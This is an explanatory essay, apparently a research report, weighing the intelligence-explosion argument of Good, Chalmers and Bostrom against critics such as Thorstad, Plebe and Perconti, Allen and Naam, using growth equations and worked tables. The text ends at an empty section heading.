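# Can self-improving AI outpace the growing difficulty of designing it? The singularity hypothesis and the case for a slowdown

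## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

According to the singularity hypothesis, once AI systems can design their own successors, each will build a better system that is also a better designer, and AI will soon far surpass human ability. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes it as the view that self-improving artificial agents will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks its defenders have not adequately supported the growth assumptions it needs, and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

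The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that people would never need to invent anything else. He had sketched the same idea a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he guessed, "for what it is worth", that the date would be 1978. The date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns what would happen after such a machine arrives.

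The opposing claim is that the difficulty of designing better minds grows faster than the designer's ability. Plebe and Perconti (2011) named this claim in *The slowdown hypothesis*. They accept that people may one day build intelligent machines, and they find none of the philosophical objections compelling, but they doubt that progress would then accelerate. They argue that in the history of AI and neuroscience, each success at simulating some piece of human behaviour has also revealed how complicated the rest is, so progress has slowed. They concede that they have no conclusive argument that this must always happen, but they think there is good empirical evidence that it has.

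Good had considered a similar idea in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might face "insuperable problems of organisation", as a company or country can when it grows too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, and he thought it "odds on" that machines had no such limit.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

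People on both sides use "self-improving AI" for several different situations, and evidence for one of them often gets counted as evidence for another.

The mildest is **AI that helps with AI research**. *Recursive self-improvement* is the usual term for the loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which in turn help more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it in roughly this way and adds only that the loop "could potentially" become explosive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is just as inclusive: he counts cases where people still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Other authors keep the term for full automation, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on a different term. Here it has the wide meaning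 and implies nothing about acceleration. In that sense it has already begun: at the AI company Anthropic, AI systems did 26% of internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

Help of this kind can make research much faster without making it accelerate. Suppose AI gave all AI research a one-time, permanent tenfold speedup. The world would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous in itself. But progress would follow the same curve in a tenth of the time, so a slowdown due after thirty years would arrive after three.

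**Full automation** means that AI does all the research that people used to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from AI merely being able to do the research. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from AI's ability, and Cunningham and colleagues cite his passage as an example of an inference that doesn't follow. The explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the self-improvement loop stalls on some input that AI cannot supply.

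For example, a laboratory might have no human researchers, a fixed stock of chips, and an AI that takes one year to double its own research ability.

- If the next doubling takes four times as much work, the improved AI (now twice as able) needs two years for it, then four years for the one after, then eight. No human is involved and progress is slowing down.
- If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year.
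- If each takes only one and a half times as much, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into the first four years.

AI does all of the research in each case. The outcome depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

The last case is called **self-sustaining acceleration**. The growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even though nobody adds people or hardware. Progress can also speed up because companies hire more researchers and buy more chips, but that acceleration lasts only as long as the spending grows. Self-sustaining acceleration may be temporary too. Cunningham and colleagues think the strength of the feedback will probably change as AI advances, so a period of acceleration now doesn't guarantee another one later.

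Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, say 50% a year. In **super-exponential growth**, the rate rises without limit. Growth can accelerate without being super-exponential, for example if the rate climbs from 50% to 300% a year and then stays there. Ord finds a path like that plausible, with progress moving from one exponential at human speed to a steeper one at machine speed, then eventually flattening out.

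**Singular growth** is faster still and reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth with an ever-rising percentage rate is not always singular. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Its growth is super-exponential, but the quantity is finite on every date.

### What "intelligence explosion" means

The phrase "intelligence explosion" covers several of these. When Good wrote "explosive" in 1962, he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes speed but leaves the shape of the curve open. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes Good's thesis to be that machines building smarter machines could vastly exceed human intelligence, and he distinguishes this from a general speed-up of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*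 (2026), the paper behind GovAI's summary, defines an explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. A constant tenfold speed-up could meet that definition.

The weakest and strongest definitions of an "intelligence explosion" are hard to reconcile. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI that builds better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion as growth to infinity in finite time. For them, exponential growth is only the borderline between fizzling out and accelerating. Two researchers could therefore agree on a forecast and still give opposite answers to a survey question about whether to expect an explosion.

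From here on, an *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to carry AI far beyond human ability, whether or not the growth is singular. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

### The growth equation

A common way to model the feedback is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises. The constant k sets the time scale. The exponent p, the *growth exponent*, determines how strongly the present level of AI affects the speed of further progress. (Ord writes r where p stands here.)

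Let A = 1 and k = 1 at the start. A initially rises at a rate of 1, so it would double in one unit of time if that rate held. The solutions are A = (1 + t/2)² for p = 1/2, A = e^t for p = 1, and A = 1/(1 − t) for p = 2.

| Time | A if p = 1/2 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

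At time 0.9 the first two curves are still close together, at about 2.1 and 2.5, while the third has reached 10 and becomes infinite at time 1. The curves differ because the percentage growth rate, found by dividing both sides of the equation by A, is proportional to A^(p−1). When p is below 1, AI improves indefinitely but by a smaller percentage each year, because the rate falls as A rises. When p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, each gain raises the rate, which brings the next gain sooner.

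In the imaginary laboratory, the doublings take one, two and four years, which corresponds to p = 0, where A rises by the same amount every year. Plebe and Perconti are more pessimistic. In the longer version of their argument, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited, they call even indefinite linear growth questionable, which would put p below 0. But any p below 1 is enough to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in this equation.

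When p is close to 1, it is hard to tell from early measurements of AI progress whether growth is exponential or will reach infinity in finite time. With p = 1.1, A reaches infinity at time 10, but at time 0.9 it is about 2.57, compared with 2.46 under plain exponential growth. Ord points out that behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

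### Elasticity

Economists would call p an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, other things being equal. For example, a bakery with 100 bakers might hire one more without buying more ovens. If it then produces only 0.6% more bread because the bakers have to share the ovens, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6.

In the growth equation, a one per cent rise in the level of AI raises the speed of progress by about p per cent. If this elasticity, p, is above 1, speed rises by a larger percentage than the level does, and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the total elasticity, added up across all the routes by which better AI speeds up further improvement, exceeds 1. They don't assume that this total stays constant.

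This threshold differs from the one in a nuclear chain reaction, though the comparison comes up often. Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and he sorts the possible futures into a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion" according to the return on reinvested intelligence. He adds that he intends no argument by analogy. When each neutron leads on average to more than one new one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially (corresponding to p = 1), so a reactor can run away without its percentage growth rate rising.

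### Infinity, and what A measures

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite. He reads models with that result as descriptions that stop fitting at some point before the critical date, when the curve reaches infinity. Chips and training data have limits, and so, probably, does the speed at which one round of improvement can follow another. Exponential models also stop fitting eventually. They describe an animal population well, for example, until overcrowding sets in. If the ceiling for AI is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a singular curve may still match most of the climb better than an exponential does, and explain why the climb keeps getting steeper. The critical date is also useful because something that the equation leaves out must have taken over by then.

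The equation produces singular growth whenever p is above 1, so it cannot represent acceleration without a singularity. Ord shows that this restriction comes from using a power of A by replacing A^p with A log A. Starting from A = 2 with k = 1, A then reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating is therefore not yet evidence of singular growth.

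What A measures also matters. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds. Ord points out that whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on this kind of choice, but switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity. In many recent models, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. An explosion in A would then be what Ord calls a "labour explosion", which produces a vast number of AI researchers but not necessarily smarter ones.

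On any of these measures, Good and his critics disagree about the size of p. More able AI raises p because it can do more research. Harder-to-find improvements and duplicated research lower it. The dispute is about whether, as AI improves, the research it can do grows faster than the research needed for the next improvement.

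## The argument that AI systems designing AI systems leads to an explosion

Good got from the first machine that designs better than people to an explosion in two sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

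1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to build a better one, such as a war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

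Two arguments support the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, ought to do so faster. Chalmers relied mainly on the brain argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected to the evolutionary argument on the grounds that intelligent life may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and that only planets that had such luck have anyone to draw conclusions from it.

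The second premise requires a method of building AI that engineers can easily improve. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, and improving a brain simulation only makes it a more accurate copy. Machine learning does seem extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. A small extension is enough, because this premise only requires AI to get from human level to somewhere above it.

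### Repeating the step

The explosion comes from the third premise. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator by some margin δ. Chalmers claims that AI₁ will create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, that AI₂ will create an AI₃ that improves on AI₂ by at least δ, and so on until the steps add up to superintelligence. The chain continues because of what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

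Suppose people build an AI₁ that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, AI₁ is also at least 10% better at designing. The best system it can build, AI₂, is then at least 10% more intelligent than AI₁, the best system people can build. So AI₂ reaches at least 1.21 times the human level, and AI₃ at least 1.33 times. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, it arrives by the 49th generation.

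The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. If every generation takes equally long, intelligence grows exponentially, which corresponds to p = 1 in the growth equation, just short of self-sustaining acceleration. Chalmers bases his "within decades" on a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so later steps will take less time than the first. But he could be right about superintelligence even if the percentage growth rate never rises, since forty-nine generations fit into thirty years if each takes about seven months.

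A parody shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching as well. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the teaching argument fails because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily train pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

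### What could stop the chain

Chalmers lists the ways his argument could fail under three headings.

*Structural obstacles* prevent one generation's gains from leading to equal gains in the next. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He doubts both, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. Diminishing returns worry him more. A 10% improvement might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence only about 21% above the human level.

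The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because each step is at least δ. This keeps the argument valid but doesn't show that real AI systems would improve by that much at each step, and Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question.

Chalmers offers only brief evidence for the thesis. He says that even among people, fairly small differences in designing ability seem to make a large difference to the result. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers also makes the thesis easier to defend by requiring it to hold for only one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If intelligence did level off, speed might make up for some of the loss. In his reply,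 he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be far beyond people even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

*Correlation obstacles* concern which abilities would explode. Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property, so Chalmers restates the argument for any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability. For example, better programmers can write programs that program better still. Other abilities will explode too only if they improve along with programming. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and he calls the general question open.

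*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters, and he thinks the most likely ones are motivational: people or AI systems could build a successor but choose not to. An AI+ might be intelligent enough to realise that creating a more capable successor is against its own interests.

Of these obstacles, the structural ones most directly affect the growth exponent. Chalmers suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, so he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

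### Effort divided by difficulty

A designer's progress depends on how much effort goes into the next system and on how hard that system is to build. The proportionality thesis runs these together. Bostrom separated them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with an equation that can be written as

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence and O is *optimisation power*, which Thorstad explains as design effort weighted by its quality. R is *recalcitrance*, the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

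*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Sebastian Benthall, 2015) examines different assumptions about recalcitrance, R. It sets optimisation power to αI + β, where αI is the AI's own effort and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k. The outside researchers matter less as the AI improves, and growth approaches an exponential with rate α/k. Benthall calls this the "intelligence explosion" that gives Bostrom's argument its force, although this report treats growth at a constant percentage rate as only the borderline case.

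He then lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, as it might if a system makes the easiest improvements first and has to search longer for each later one. The effort and the difficulty now grow in step, so dI/dt levels off at a constant and growth becomes linear. The simplest versions, with no outside help and I = 1 at the start, are:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence at time t | Growth |
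|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | singular |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | e^t | exponential |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | linear |

The three rows correspond to growth exponents of 2, 1 and 0. More generally, if effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is proportional to I^m, then p = 1 − m. On these assumptions, the percentage growth rate rises only if AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, and it falls if AI gets even slightly harder to improve.

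Growth under Benthall's linear model can look exponential for a long time. If O = I and R = 1 + I/100, intelligence rises at a speed of 0.99 when I = 1, almost the same as under constant recalcitrance. At I = 100 the speed is 50, half of what constant recalcitrance would give, and it never reaches 100. Early exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about what happens later.

Benthall tries to show that recalcitrance becomes very high by examining one task, prediction. An AI that predicts by Bayesian inference, which means updating the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in, can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better initial probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them. Or it can get better data, which requires interaction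 with the outside world. He concludes that a system cannot improve very far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. The limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far below them a human-level AI would start, so there might still be room for a large increase. He acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

In Bostrom's most explosive case, shown in the first row of the table, recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This assumes that outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system begins by contributing as much effort as they do and contributes more as it improves. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives Bostrom's three speeds for the transition from human-level AI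 to superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was highly likely.

### The case against the growth assumptions

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad concentrates on growth, which the commentators on Chalmers had not done. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect rapid growth to continue for many orders of magnitude after that.

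He objects to Chalmers that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then, but the proportionality thesis has to hold over a long series of later generations, and one early observation is little evidence about those. As a warning, he gives the example of world population, which grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century. In a famous model from 1960, it reached infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

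The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "designing ability" throughout, as Chalmers's restated argument allows, doesn't fix the example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Both objections are sound, and they leave almost no direct evidence for the thesis.

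Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds none of them strong enough. Three are that engineers could simplify simulated brains, train AI on far more text or run it on better hardware. Thorstad considers these plausible but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that AI might start to improve quickly once its own general reasoning drives the work. He thinks these only restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* argues that gains from unused hardware and data happen only once, so the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in effort.

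Thorstad also gives general reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, and chips run into limits of energy, cost and atomic size. One slow component can also hold back a whole system. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence.

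Readers of the paper have replied that scarce inputs can often replace one another. A company that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. They also point out that economic models with strongly diminishing returns can still produce singular growth, provided that AI can do people's work and the extra output pays for more AI. This second reply doesn't refute Thorstad's argument, because he offers diminishing returns as a reason to doubt an explosion, not as proof that one is impossible. But it does mean that little can be concluded from diminishing returns until someone measures how strong they are.

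Another complaint is that he doesn't make clear what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy him. A reasonable answer is that researchers can try to measure effort and difficulty in advance.

Thorstad's objections are also stronger against Bostrom than against Chalmers. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he treats as too slow for an explosion. That rate is fast enough for Chalmers, who claims only that superintelligence will follow AI+ within decades.

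### Which scale to measure intelligence on

All of these arguments rely on numerical measures of intelligence, and Benthall notes that Bostrom never provides units for it. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose successive systems score 100, 110 and 121, a steady gain of 10%. If we instead take the natural logarithm of each score, the same systems score 4.61, 4.70 and 4.80. The gains are then about 2.1% and 2.0%, and they fall to about 1% by the 49th generation. The proportionality thesis is therefore true on the first scale but false on the second, although the systems are identical. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but we can't tell by intuition how many times more intelligent a person is than a mouse.

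The same problem affects the dispute about Bostrom's evidence. Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. He assumed that this growth had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance increased. That is true if we measure progress in doublings. But at one doubling every two years, the last doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware.

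To support that claim, he notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. They found similar patterns in protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

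The chess result does not by itself show that returns diminish, because a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Elo ratings are logarithms of what Ord calls a player's strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 points, strength is proportional to computing power. If it adds 200, strength grows as the square root of computing power. Both cases produce a straight line on the Elo chart.

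Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure with consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess are one candidate. But these odds don't prove Chalmers right, because neither Elo points nor odds measure the ability to design AI. To study the feedback loop, we need a scale on which we know how much a given increase speeds up research.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice between a quantity and its logarithm:

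| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| Exponential: e^t | Linear: t |
| Super-exponential without a singularity: 2^(e^t) | Exponential |
| Singular: 1/(1 − t) | Singular, at the same date |

The first two rows change category, but the third doesn't. Ord's explanation is that a quantity grows without bound exactly when its logarithm does, so if one becomes infinite by a certain date, the other must too. In the third row, log A is only 2.3 at time 0.9 and 4.6 at time 0.99, but it grows without limit as time approaches 1. The singularity therefore remains on any measure that grows without bound whenever the original measure does.

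Not all measures are related in this way. A percentage score cannot go above 100, so another measure of the same system can become infinite while the percentage stays finite. Ord's example is the *mean time between failures*, which engineers use to describe how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If an AI fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month, it fails on average once in 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five months, once in 100 after nine months, and never after ten months. The average number of tasks per failure follows the growth equation with p = 2 and reaches infinity at ten months, even though the success rate has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

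Ord compares this with what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way they describe something and disappears when they describe it differently. He thinks a widely used measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The research organisation METR estimates the *time horizon* of AI models, the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they are, but it might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work. Ord also doubts that such a measure could drive an explosion, because the length of a task becomes infinite, not the speed at which AI improves.

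## The argument that better minds get harder to design faster than designers improve

Thorstad complains that nobody has given good reasons to expect AI to keep improving at an explosive rate. Other critics go further and argue that its progress would slow down. Their case has three premises:

1. More capable minds are more complex.
2. More complex minds cost more to understand and improve.
3. That cost rises faster than the designer's ability.

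"Cost" here means the work needed for the next improvement of a fixed percentage. In the imaginary laboratory, progress could accelerate even though each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, so the critics need their third premise as well as the first two to conclude that progress will slow.

No single author defends the whole argument. Plebe and Perconti, like Paul Allen and Mark Greaves in the same year, use the history of neuroscience and AI to argue that minds turn out to be harder to understand as researchers learn more about them. The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, says little about understanding minds but proposes a formula for how fast the difficulty of designing them rises. All of them more or less assume that a better mind is a more complex one. Why complexity should make each change harder depends largely on how the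 parts of a design interact, which none of them examines closely.

### What happened after three breakthroughs

Plebe and Perconti support their hypothesis with three cases in which a great success led to disappointment.

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells respond to visual signals in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. By 1980 other researchers had simulated these cells mathematically, and many hoped this would lead to artificial vision as good as human vision. According to Plebe and Perconti, the next forty years brought no similar discovery. The success also drew researchers to V1, which turned out to do only a small part of the work of seeing, and the simplest.

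Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical activity of nerve cells in 1952. Decades later, programmers used them to build a powerful simulator. But nobody has since produced a mathematical model of similar importance for the brain, and Plebe and Perconti say that even basic processes, such as signaling between cells, still lack one.

The third case is language. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network that picked up some grammar and meaning from a vocabulary of only a few words. People expected fast progress to follow. Twenty years later, Plebe and Perconti found no model with comparable results, and researchers had needed much more complex systems to make minor improvements.

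Three chosen cases can't establish the pace of a whole field. Great discoveries are rare, so the years after one will usually look slow. A task can also turn out to be bigger than expected without getting harder as it goes on. When researchers learned how little of seeing happens in V1, they had to push back their expected date for artificial vision, but that doesn't mean the next step was harder than the last.

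The language case is better evidence, because here the authors do claim that further gains took more complex systems. But it has held up least well. Language models now write fluently about almost any subject, and engineers built them by training large networks on huge amounts of text, without first working out how the brain handles grammar.

Plebe and Perconti have another argument that relies less on history. They think singularity theorists treat intelligence as a set of skills inside one individual that could gradually be improved, whereas cognitive scientists now see it as partly social. People understand each other by imagining themselves in another person's place. Plebe and Perconti think this requires consciousness, so a machine with human-like intelligence would need a social kind of consciousness. Because consciousness looks more puzzling the more people study it, they count it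 as another example of the slowdown.

A reader who commented on their abstract found this illogical. If intelligence requires consciousness, then anyone who builds intelligence also builds consciousness, and if it doesn't, engineers can ignore consciousness. Either way, there is no extra task. That seems right, although building intelligence could still be harder than it looked.

In another chapter of the same collection, Muehlhauser (2012) cites Plebe and Perconti when he declines to assume that AI progress will accelerate rather than slow down. He ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, so not everyone who worried about superintelligence based their case on acceleration.

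### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Allen and his colleague Greaves gave the slowdown its best-known name, the "complexity brake", in an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the century's early years. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their central claim that the closer scientists look at neurons, the more variation they find between them, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand as they learn more.

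They used the brake to dispute Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software in three ways: by understanding the brain scientifically in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. Duplicating a brain would also be difficult. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

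A commenter in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* objected that Allen focuses too much on copying human intelligence. Allen did allow for building AI from scratch, but his complexity brake applies mainly to the study of brains.

In his rebuttal, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had not answered the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments is that specifying a brain takes little information. The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, but it is very repetitive, and in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* Kurzweil estimates that it could be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The genome contains the design of the brain, so he concludes that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain that grows from it.

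A human brain has well over a hundred trillion connections between its nerve cells. Listing them at one byte each would take about two million times as much space as a compressed genome of 50 million bytes, so the genome can't specify them one by one. It has to work by rules that apply repeatedly as the brain grows. This is a good reason to doubt that a capable mind needs an equally complex design.

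But a short design may still be hard to find or improve. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) discusses inferring the brain's complexity from the genome, and notes that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone. Kurzweil's byte count also leaves out the living cell in which the genome works and the years of experience a brain needs before it can do much.

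In machine learning, too, the design can be much simpler than the result. Engineers can write a fairly short training program that produces a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and they can improve the program without understanding what the numbers do. This lets them avoid much of the difficulty that Allen and Greaves describe. An AI working on its successor would also have an advantage over a neuroscientist, because it could inspect every parameter of its own network and experiment on exact copies. It might still not understand what it found, but slow progress in neuroscience is weak evidence that this kind of research would slow down too.

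### A designer who faces a square law

Naam's argument, which applies directly to AI that designs AI, begins with computational chemistry. To predict exactly how a molecule behaves, chemists would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, which takes far too much computing for anything with more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, but even the fastest and least accurate ones need four times as much computing for a problem twice as large. Naam asks what would happen if designing minds were equally hard, so that a mind twice as intelligent took four times as much work.

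Paul Baumbart, a reader of his blog, charted the answer. The chart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which avoids the problem of units because a designer at level 2 does twice as much research in the same time as one at level 1.

Suppose a human team at level 1 builds an AI of level 2. On the square law, this takes 2² = 4 units of work. The AI is twice as capable, so it can do 8 units in the same time, enough to build a successor of level √8, or about 2.83, a gain of 41%. That successor can do 11.3 units and build a mind of level 3.36, a gain of 19%. The levels approach 4 but never pass it, because a designer at level 4 does 16 units of work per round, which is just enough to build another mind of level 4.

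In an earlier version of the post, Naam said that the first AI would design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern objected in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam got 70% by dividing by √2 when he should have multiplied. His updated text gives a gain of 40%, so this objection no longer applies.

The ceiling depends heavily on how fast difficulty rises. Each row of the table assumes that the work required to design a mind grows as a different power of the mind's level. In every row, the team builds an AI of level 2 in the first round.

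| Work to build a mind of level I | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| I^1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 2,048 |
| I^1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 8 |
| I² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| I³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. He has to include the near-linear case because with a power of 1.1 (second row), each gain is a smaller percentage than the last, but the AI is still about a thousand times as able as the whole human team after 25 rounds.

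Even a ceiling of 4 is higher than it sounds, because level 1 is the combined ability of everyone who built the first AI. Naam thinks that the first AI to surpass a single person would fall far short of such a team, which may include tens of thousands of people. But by his formula, an AI with half the team's ability would go from 0.5 to 1.41, then 2.38, then 3.08, towards the same ceiling of 4. Gwern points out that neither Good nor the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", required intelligence to increase forever. It matters where the improvement stops, and it could stop well above the human level.

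### Which assumptions produce the ceiling

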